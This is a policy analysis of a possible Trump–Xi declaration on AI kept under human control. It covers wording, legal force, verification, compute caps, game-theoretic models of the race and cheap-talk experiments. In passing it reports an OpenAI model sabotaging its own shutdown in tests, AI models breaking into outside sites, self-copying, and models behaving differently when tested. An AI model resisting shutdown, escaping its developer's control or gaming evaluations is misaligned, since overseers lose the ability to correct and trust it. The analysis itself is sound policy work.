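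But "control" can have other meanings in Chinese policy. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In the same speech he called for AI chips and software that are "independent and controllable", meaning that foreign governments cannot cut China off from them. China's rules for chatbots use a third sense throughout, which is the party's control over what AI systems tell Chinese citizens. The November phrase "under human control" is clearer than "controllable" because it specifies who has control, so an American negotiator would want the longer phrase in the Chinese text.

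Beijing still has ambitious goals for AI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Under its "AI Plus" policy, announced in August 2025, the government wants adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 90 per cent by 2030. In its recommendations that October for the next five-year plan, the party urged the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's applications in industry. These goals are about spreading AI through the economy and leading in research, and they do not mention building superintelligence before the Americans. That supports the view that the two countries want different things from AI, but a country that is not seeking superintelligence could still develop systems that its engineers cannot control.

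Xi also describes the rivalry differently. In Washington in September, he acknowledged that China and the United States compete in AI but said they had even more reason to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). The leaders' positions are closer than their language suggests. Both want their own country to lead, both have endorsed some form of human control, and neither has accepted that AI development should slow down.

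### How the official texts compare with the 1985 statement

Reagan and Gorbachev declared in a single joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they included several practical commitments. The nearest equivalents for AI are scattered among texts by different governments and officials.

| In the 1985 statement | Nearest official words on AI by December 5, 2026 | Who issued them |
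|---|---|---|
| Nobody can win a nuclear war | None on winning. On the danger alone, "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| Nobody must fight one | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Xi, in China's readout of November 19, 2026 |
| Neither side will seek military superiority | None. Both governments have plans to lead in AI | – |
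| Arms talks will speed up | A dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits | Both governments, in separate texts of September 2026 |
| Any agreement will include effective verification | None | – |
| The leaders will meet again | Each president intends to attend the summit that the other hosts | China's list of September 2026 |

As of December 5, 2026, Trump and Xi had issued no joint text saying that an AI race has no winner or that neither country would gain from AI outside human control. Neither government had promised in any shared text to hold back its AI development.

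The judgement about winning matters more to the proposals than any other part of the 1985 statement that has no counterpart for AI, because it distinguishes the claim that nobody can win from ordinary concern about safety. Nearly every official text on AI mentions risk, but a government can warn of a risk and still expect to win. Xi's line about human control sets a standard for how both countries should behave, but it gives no reason why a country that got ahead by ignoring that standard would regret it.

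Xi's statement is nonetheless the easiest one for the two governments to share. Washington would only have to print the same words in its own readout, as both governments did with the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima. Trump has said nothing in public against human control of AI, and Bessent has already endorsed it for major military operations. Sharing Xi's statement would still fall well short of saying, as Beall told Congress, that nobody can win the race. Before the two presidents could say that, Trump would have to qualify a slogan and Xi would have to acknowledge that China is in the race.

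Trump and Xi may soon have another opportunity to discuss AI. AsiaOne reports that they are to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to discuss cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce.

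## What a declaration would commit the two states to

If Trump and Xi issued a declaration on AI in Miami, it would almost certainly create no obligation under international law. It could still commit both governments politically, but how far would depend on its wording and on any definitions, tests or limits they attached to it.

### Treaties and political commitments

Governments make a treaty only if they intend to bind themselves in law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to recognise that intention. In June, Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented five draft conclusions from the commission's drafting committee. Under these conclusions, a lawyer would first look for a statement in the text that it is or is not binding. Without one, the lawyer would weigh the other evidence as a whole,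 including the circumstances in which the text was adopted and how the governments behaved afterwards. A statement that the text is not binding is only "normally sufficient", because other clauses may contradict it.

Neither a document's title nor the rank of the people who issue it determines whether it is legally binding. In 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey announced in a joint communiqué that the International Court of Justice should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece brought the case, but in 1978 the court ruled that the communiqué did not give it jurisdiction, as a State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, recounts. In 2017, however, the court held that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was binding, although governments often use that title for documents that are not. A sentence from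 Trump and Xi about the dangers of AI would be further from a treaty than the Greek–Turkish communiqué, which at least named a court.

Negotiators signal whether they intend a text to be binding partly through their choice of verbs. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department advises them to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in political texts and to prefer "should", "intend to" or "expect to". Leaders do not always follow such advice. Reagan and Gorbachev "agreed" that nobody could win a nuclear war, and the list of results that China's foreign ministry published in September 2026 uses "agree" for both the AI dialogue and the incident channel, though neither text is a treaty.

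The words after the verb often matter more than the verb itself. Governments that agree *to* set up a channel are promising to do something, but if they agree *that* a war cannot be won, they are stating a belief. Chinese diplomats usually use *tongyi* ("consent to") for a promise and *yizhi renwei* ("both hold that") for an opinion. "Affirm", the verb in the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, is normally used to restate a position that a government already holds. "Share the view" is weaker still, because it means only that the two governments have the same opinion. Either government could later change its mind without breaking a promise, though doing so might be embarrassing.

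### Whether a later president would have to keep it

An American president can make a political commitment without the Senate. A president can also withdraw from one alone, Mulligan (2023) concludes in *International Law and Agreements*, an analysis for Congress. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could drop the declaration on the first day. Xi has no term limit, so Beijing has more reason than Washington to worry about a change of leader in the other country. A treaty would be only slightly harder to abandon. Trump took the United States out of one, the INF Treaty, in 2019.

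The State Department has treated political commitments as promises, even though they are not legally binding. It said that a government could abandon some declarations exchanged alongside START "without legal penalty", but that the other side had every reason to expect compliance until then. Henry Kissinger told senators in 1975 that political assurances engage the good faith of the United States as long as the circumstances behind them last. With AI, those circumstances could change within months, and a president who wanted to drop the declaration could cite a new model as the reason.

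Washington and Beijing have long argued over a text of this kind. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. John Holdridge, an assistant secretary of state, told the Senate that the communiqué was "not a treaty or agreement but a statement of future U.S. policy", and that Washington would carry it out "in accordance with our understanding of it". The United States still sells arms to Taiwan, and Beijing still accuses it of violating the communiqué. The two governments could likewise quote an AI declaration against each other for decades, with neither able to take the dispute to court.

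Congress would probably receive the text of a declaration. Since 2022 the law has required the secretary of state to send Congress non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The law exempts documents made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also doesn't explicitly require non-binding oral understandings to be written down, such as the one on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

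A declaration would not give Trump any new legal power over AI companies, because a non-binding document does not change the law. Existing law can still give the government substantial power over these companies. Brookings reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and the newly released Fable 5, and that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5. It could use such powers to carry out a declaration, but they do not depend on one.

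### The two halves of the 1985 sentence

The 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" combines a claim of fact with a rule. A government can contradict the claim or act as if it were false, but it can violate only the rule, which it would do by starting a nuclear war. The rule was unusually easy to apply because no such war had begun in 1985, everyone would notice if one did, and somebody would have to give the order.

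The rule would not work with "AI race" in place of "nuclear war", because on many accounts the race has already started, so the two presidents would be breaking the rule on the day they signed it. They could instead say that the race must stop, but that would be a promise to slow AI development, which neither has been willing to make.

The analogy also breaks down because an AI race corresponds to the nuclear arms race, not to nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, while their governments continued the arms race that might have led to one. A closer AI version would state that a superintelligence outside human control would be a victory for nobody and that nobody must ever build one. Because nobody has built one yet, both presidents could sign that statement without condemning their companies' current work.

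This version has a different weakness, because developers could break the rule without intending to or knowing it, unlike a leader who starts a nuclear war. Engineers might believe they controlled a system until they found copies of it on other people's computers, when it would be too late to obey the rule. To guide anyone's conduct, the rule would have to cover something engineers can recognise beforehand, such as a failed safety test or a training run above a certain size.

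### Four possible wordings

The sentences in this table are illustrations, and neither government has proposed them.

| Illustrative wording | Conduct it would forbid | Conduct it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither side benefits from AI that humans cannot control." | Nothing directly, though a government could not sincerely sign it while planning to release a self-copying AI system into its rival's networks with no way to recall it | Doubling investment in frontier models the next day without any extra safety work |
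| "An uncontrolled AI race cannot be won." | Nothing directly, though it would contradict a policy of skipping safety tests to reach superintelligence first | A fast race that each government describes as controlled |
| "Neither side will build AI that it cannot control." | Continuing to train a model after the government's own testers report that they cannot reliably shut it down | Training a much more capable model without testing it, if officials believe that they can control it |
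| "Neither side will seek decisive superiority through AI." | A programme to find and disable all of the rival's nuclear forces with AI | Rushing out an unsafe model for commercial reasons, or seeking a lead that falls short of "decisive" |

The sentence about benefits is the easiest to sign. It resembles the acknowledgement of shared risk that Beall and others have requested, and neither president would have to admit to being in a race. But it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an American company estimates a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its next model. Washington could agree that it would not benefit from that outcome and still let the company go ahead for the benefits it expects in the other 95 per cent of cases. The promise not to build uncontrollable AI has the same gap, since officials could call a system controllable if it had a 95 per cent chance of staying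 under control.

The phrase "an uncontrolled AI race" could mean a race without rules or a race to build systems that nobody controls, although grammatically "uncontrolled" describes the race. Under the first meaning, the two governments might need only a hotline and a few safety standards to say that their race was now controlled, and the declaration's claim that such a race cannot be won would no longer apply to it. Translators into Chinese would probably have to choose between the two meanings. "A race to build AI that nobody can control" would be clumsier but would avoid the problem.

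A promise not to build uncontrollable AI, which looks like the strongest of the four, would have to cover anyone in each country's jurisdiction. Private companies build the leading American systems, so Washington could otherwise truthfully say that it had built nothing. The promise would also have to cover what happens after release. Almost all of China's models are open, which means that users can download and change them without the developer's knowledge. They could remove the safeguards from a model that its developer had controlled before release.

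Both countries could keep the pledge not to seek decisive superiority and still lose control of an AI system that one of them had built for a commercial purpose, such as selling advertising. The pledge would also revive the dispute over the 1985 statement, which left "superiority" undefined. Adding "decisive" raises the threshold but provides no way to measure it. Beijing could call American chip controls an attempt to gain decisive superiority, while Washington could call them a way to prevent China from gaining it.

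### Who decides what is "uncontrolled"

Three of these wordings depend on whether an AI system or a race is under control, and each government would judge that for its own side. Lawyers call such a commitment self-judging. Neither government is likely to announce that its country's most valuable company has built something it cannot control, and each could easily say that the wording described the other side's AI.

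The two states could disagree about whether an AI system was under control without either of them lying. In Palisade Research's tests, OpenAI's o3 model occasionally sabotaged its own shutdown even when told to allow it. An American official could say that o3 was under control because an engineer could always switch off the computers running it, while a Chinese official could say that it was not, since it had disobeyed a direct instruction. Each official might well have argued the opposite if a Chinese company had built o3.

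The 1985 rule did not depend on each state's own judgement in this way, because neither Moscow nor Washington could have launched its missiles and then denied that this was nuclear war. For an AI declaration to be as clear, the two governments would have to rely partly on facts that both could check instead of on their own judgement.

### Additions that would give the words content

The easiest addition would be a shared definition of loss of control. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, take up a suggestion from the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer that the AI dialogue should begin with "a shared understanding of risk". Officials could list the events that count instead of debating an abstract definition. The list might include a system that copies itself to computers its operators have not authorised, or one that keeps running after a valid order to shut down. This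 would reveal no secrets, but a list that included the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could embarrass the United States, which would be admitting to the first known cases. Narrowing the list to exclude them might leave it covering nothing that has ever happened.

Reporting incidents would be a larger concession, because a government that reports a failure also reveals a weakness to its rival. Use of the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is still voluntary. To make reporting mandatory, the two governments would need to agree on a threshold, a deadline and an office to call. They might promise, for instance, to report within 24 hours of learning that a model had copied itself outside its developer's data centre. Neither could be sure that the other was reporting everything, but a government that concealed an incident would risk exposure if the model turned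 up on the other country's networks.

The two governments could also promise to publish safety research, as the Center for American Progress has proposed. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest exchanges between experts on alignment, on keeping models inside safe environments and on protecting them from attack. They think open models are a good subject for joint work because nobody yet knows how to keep safeguards working when users can alter the model. Anyone can check whether a paper has been published, but not what it leaves out. Companies might object that some safety methods also make models more useful, so publishing them would help competitors.

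Agreed tests would be the first addition that could stop a company from releasing a product. They would go beyond the comparison of methods that MacCarthy and Schonander want, because both countries would have to use the same tasks, pass mark and consequence for failing. The pass mark would be hard to set. If a model obeyed a shutdown order in all of 1,000 trials, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would disobey less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, which could still mean 3,000 refusals in a million orders. Even that assumes the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, which leading models do not always do.

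The governments would also have to decide who ran the tests. When MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July 2026, the US government was restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Chinese testers are therefore unlikely to examine the most capable American models. Each country would probably test its own models and report the results, so each would again judge its own compliance, though on a much narrower question.

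Agreeing on any test would require specialists on both sides. At Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift from AI risks towards politics and trade.

### Limits on training

The most demanding addition would be a verified limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may train. The most detailed plan for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead.

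The draft limits the computing used to train a system, which largely avoids the need to judge whether the system is under control. The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. Any unauthorised training that exceeds them counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

| Computing used in one training run | Rule in the draft |
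|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models but could give them no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

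To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities declared to a new international body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would watch broken chips being destroyed.

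Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips because someone who hid a cluster just below it could break the ban only very slowly. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft treats chips with fast connections between them as one cluster, to stop people from dividing a large cluster into small ones.

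A limit on computing would become less effective over time without limits on research. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would probably also face a constitutional challenge.

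The two countries also could not do this alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Their coalition would press other states to join, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going further if necessary. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing does not accept it as a state that could sign a treaty. The draft proposes copying the arrangement under which Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors.

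Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that neither government is yet worried enough to sign it. They propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A joint declaration could be an early stage, but acknowledging a shared risk is a much smaller commitment than admitting Chinese inspectors to an American data centre.

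### What inspectors could and could not check

Sullivan doubts that governments can verify limits on AI as they verified limits on missiles. Sensors can detect missiles and warheads. An inspector cannot count algorithms that way, and would find it even harder to determine everything an algorithm can do.

Sullivan gives four other reasons why AI needs a different approach from arms control:

- The line between a nuclear power station and a nuclear weapon is fairly clear, and international inspectors have long experience of policing it. The same AI model can advance science and help someone kill.
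- Arms control dealt mainly with threats between states, whereas AI also brings threats from terrorists and from misaligned systems.
- Many competing companies drive American AI development, so more people have to take part in the talks.
- Governments knew roughly what a nuclear weapon would do, but experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance.

Scher and colleagues respond to the point about verification by proposing to count chips instead of algorithms. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments could look for these chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. This part of the plan is plausible because a large data centre is hard to hide.

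Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Scher and colleagues think this would at first require continuous physical access, because tamper-resistant devices for reporting chip use are not ready. The plan also depends on training remaining the main source of progress. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved results by giving a finished model more computing while it works on a problem, which a limit on training would not restrict. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their agreement would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that delay could weaken it. Their confidence in the inspections deserves some caution because they favour a halt.

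They largely agree with Sullivan about what a model can do. They would prefer to limit the abilities of AI systems directly, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, so they limit the amount of computing instead. Inspectors might confirm that a company had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without learning whether the company could control the resulting model.

A declaration that nobody benefits from uncontrollable AI would give inspectors nothing to check. If Trump and Xi also promised not to build such AI, their officials could start verifying that promise by counting chips and data centres, but for now each government would have to trust the other's account of what was running inside.

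## How a declaration could change what states and companies do

A government that cannot see inside its rival's data centres has to guess what the rival will do there. A declaration could change that guess, and so change how the government acts, but only if the government would hold back when it expected its rival to do the same.

### Expectations in a two-state game

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their most advanced AI work or race. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each result is for the state making the choice.

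| This state's choice | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A state that races alone gains a lead but also faces a more dangerous technology, so it gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. This is an assurance game, in which each state does better by matching the other. Holding back gets it 4 rather than 3 if the other state holds back, and racing gets it 2 rather than 0 if the other state races.

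Let *p* be one state's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to *p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 70 per cent it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it restrains itself. A declaration that raised both governments' estimates by ten points would therefore stop the race if they started at 60 per cent, but not if they started at 20 per cent.

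Now suppose that racing while the other state holds back is worth 5, perhaps because leaders expect the winner to dominate the world and keep its AI under control. The expected value of racing is then 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, because 5 is better than 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises about intentions cannot help.

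### Which game the two countries are in

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known paper to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but it does so only under one condition. In its model, each of two countries develops AGI either at a normal pace or at a faster one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, *c*, because of the danger.

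The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than the shared cost *c*. If *c* is greater, they are in a coordination game structured like the assurance game. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, then (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If *c* is 1, both countries race whatever each expects the other to do. If *c* is 3, restraint becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival restrains reaches 2/3. If *c* is 10, a chance of 1/5 is enough.

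A declaration might therefore change conduct by changing beliefs about the danger as well as beliefs about the rival. An American official who learned that Xi took loss of control seriously might raise their estimate of *c*. But a president who calls the danger a "hoax", as Trump did in September 2026, estimates *c* at close to zero, which in this model leaves the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

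Katzke and Futerman think that states are in an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it shows restraint alone. A state should then show restraint if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is assumed to be worth much more than racing alone, which a defender of racing would dispute.

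The two countries may also be in different positions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard, and assume that a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear the catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they are nearly level and fear it less, both race. In between there is an assurance game, but also a case in which the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to win. In that last case, a declaration would hold back only the leader. Two of the paper's seven contributors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but sceptics can also draw a good argument from the model.

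*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, has a more pessimistic result. In the simplest version of its model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other.

Mutual restraint may also be worth less than the first table assumes. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two governments build the world's best AI laboratory together and share its models. They point out that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on houses and hospitals, while one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. That loss would lower the 4 that the first table gives mutual restraint, and if the value fell below 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did. Their objection is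 weaker against a declaration that covers only AI nobody can control, because both countries could keep developing other AI.

Nobody can measure these payoffs, so the two leaders will have to rely on their own judgment of them, which may change as the technology advances. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, a country tempted by the prize may still hold back as long as cautious development brings greater benefits in the meantime and AGI seems far off. Those benefits count for less as AGI comes closer. Even if Trump and Xi kept a declaration easily for years, they might therefore struggle to keep it in the months when it mattered most.

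### Aumann's objection

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that bind nobody and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such messages should make no difference even in an assurance game like the one in the first table. A state that means to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it will promise restraint to get its rival to restrain. A state that means to restrain will make the same promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

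A signature is stronger evidence of restraint when a government that intends to race is less likely to sign. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing intends to show restraint, and that Beijing would certainly sign if it did. The signature leaves that chance unchanged if Beijing would also certainly sign while intending to race. But if Beijing would then sign only half the time, the signature raises the chance to two-thirds, which is just enough to make restraint worthwhile.

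Each government would learn little about the other from the easiest wordings, because even a government racing as fast as it could would lose almost nothing by acknowledging a shared risk. A statement that nobody can win the race would be more awkward for Trump because he would have to qualify his own slogan, so Beijing could learn more if he signed it.

Other economists think Aumann's test for a credible promise is too strict. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, explain the disagreement with two terms. A message is *self-committing* if the sender would want to keep to it once the other side believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender would want the other side to believe it only if it were true. In the assurance game, a promise of restraint is self-committing, because a state that expects its promise to bring restraint in return does better by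 keeping it. It is not self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise is neither self-committing nor self-signalling.

Ellingsen and Östling argue that talk can still reassure a player who doubts that the other understands the game. Here, American officials may wonder whether Chinese leaders think about loss of control at all, and Chinese officials may wonder the same about Trump. Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli, in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, study a related uncertainty, in which neither player knows whether the other would match restraint or always take advantage of it. The two presidents might remove some of this doubt by describing the danger in their own words, even if neither believed the other's promises.

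### What happened in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested Aumann's objection by paying people to play such games. In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues used a game with a safe choice worth 800 points whatever the other player did, and a risky one worth 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Messages helped a great deal, especially when both players sent them. But the game does not test Aumann's argument, because a player who meant to choose the safe option gained nothing from the other's choice and so had no reason to lie.

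Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, repeated that game and added one in which even a player who meant to play safe would earn more if the other took the risk. In the new game, the safe choice paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not. The 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester each played ten rounds, against a different opponent each time. In the sessions with messages, both players first typed what they intended to choose.

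Charness ran similar games with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. One player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. In one version, restraint became worthwhile at the same 2/3 threshold as in the first table. In the results below, "cooperated" means both players made the risky choice, or the cooperative one in the prisoner's dilemma.

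| Experiment | Who sent messages | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, fixed safe payment | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues, fixed safe payment | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, fixed safe payment | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's kind of game | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
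| Charness, Aumann's kind of game, 2/3 threshold | One player | 21% | 84% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player | Not tested | 2% |

Players of the prisoner's dilemma usually broke their promises to cooperate, as the theory predicts. They made the promise in 71 of 90 rounds and kept it in 7.

The two studies got different results for Aumann's kind of game. In Manchester, even after both players had promised to take the risk, they did so less than half the time. In Barcelona, players kept most of their promises, and they did so again when Charness used the Manchester payoffs. The difference may come from the written slips, having only one player send a message, or what the students in each city expected of one another. Blume and Ortmann (2007) note that communication affected play in both studies.

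Charness also had senders choose their move before writing the message, and receivers knew this. In a riskier version of the game, both players had cooperated 88 per cent of the time when the message came first and 13 per cent of the time without messages. With the order reversed, both cooperated 38 per cent of the time, and some groups stopped cooperating almost entirely. Governments may be closer to this reversed case, because by the time Trump and Xi signed a declaration, American and Chinese companies would already have ordered chips and begun training runs, and each side would know it.

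Students playing for about ten dollars are a poor guide to states in other ways too. In the Barcelona game with the 2/3 threshold, a player who trusted a false promise lost 20 pesetas, or about 13 cents, compared with playing safe. The players knew every payoff, chose between two simple actions and saw the result within minutes. A government would have to guess at the payoffs, could restrain some projects while speeding up others, and might not discover for years that its rival had cheated. But presidents, unlike the anonymous students, sign in public and have reputations to lose. Charness suggests that reputation could make cooperation easier outside the laboratory.

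Later experiments suggest ways to strengthen a promise. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos found that groups did better when players could gradually commit to what they said than when they could only talk. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich found that seeing a player's past actions also helped, though whether it helped more than words depended on the game. An AI declaration might be more credible if one government had just done something to its own disadvantage, such as briefing the other on an embarrassing incident.

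### The argument that China won't stop

A declaration might also matter to people who never expected to trust the other country, because they could quote it in debates at home. American officials and companies often use China as an argument against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the administration that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters said that America would otherwise lose to China. The moratorium did not become law.

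Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence meet the same argument. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues, who recount this exchange, also cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If those respondents mean it, fear of China may be one of the main things stopping politicians from acting on their view.

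Bessent said in September 2026 that "the Chinese won't pause." In terms of the two games, he was either reporting a low *p*, which Xi could raise, or giving a public excuse for a race that Washington would run anyway. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's calculation, but concedes that it might not.

If Trump and Xi issued a declaration, a senator who wanted mandatory shutdown tests could cite it in support. Opponents could no longer say that Beijing dismissed the danger, and Republican opponents would have to explain why the president had signed it. Officials who favored restraint could make the same arguments privately within the administration. Gorbachev used the sentence from his 1985 joint statement with Reagan in a similar way, though it did not win over his generals.

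Opponents would still have good answers. Unless Xi had promised to slow down, they could still truthfully say that the Chinese won't pause. If he had, opponents could say that China signed to hold America back, and ask how anyone would check that he was keeping his promise. They could cite Alibaba's plans as effectively after a declaration as before. Abiri also thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories, and those companies and politicians could turn to another argument, such as jobs.

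Abiri would attack the argument for racing directly, by denying that speed produces a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules may gain a lead of only a few months. An advantage of this reply is that it doesn't require Xi to sign a declaration. But a defender of racing could conclude from the same figures that America should develop AI faster.

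Chinese commentators make Bessent's argument in reverse. Before the September 2026 talks, China's state broadcaster said in a post that if Washington wanted to discuss rules, it must first prove that they worked against its own companies. The broadcaster asked why China should restrict its models before America had investigated Anthropic and subjected it to outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that some of this is already happening. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. American rules for American companies might therefore do more to answer the Chinese objection than a statement from the president.

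### How the words would reach companies

Companies would not be parties to the declaration, and they are also racing one another. RAND's model omits this competition because, in the model, each government guides what its companies do. In practice, an American laboratory may worry more about an American rival than about a Chinese one. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

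Restraint is harder with more players. Suppose a company with four rivals faces the payoffs in the first table, and restraint fails if even one company races. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is just below the 2/3 needed, so the company races. Two presidents could reassure each other completely without solving this problem. The companies could not safely solve it among themselves either, because competitors who agree to slow down may face antitrust suits.

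To change what companies do, a declaration would therefore have to lead officials or legislators to make rules. In the United States, they have at least three ways to do so.

Licensing is the quickest way for a declaration to change what companies do. The Trump administration has already used its secret licensing system to get OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Officials could add a condition from the declaration, such as a ban on releasing models that disobey a valid order to shut down. But as long as the rules are secret, neither Beijing nor the public could tell whether anything had changed. The system also exempts Chinese models that anyone can download, so American developers would complain that a promise made jointly with China applied only to them. And if the system covers only releases, it would miss internal models like those that broke into outside sites.

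Government agencies could also refuse to buy from developers that did not test for loss of control. The president could order this without Congress. However, a company with enough private customers could decline the contracts, and the armed forces might ask for an exemption for the models that most needed testing.

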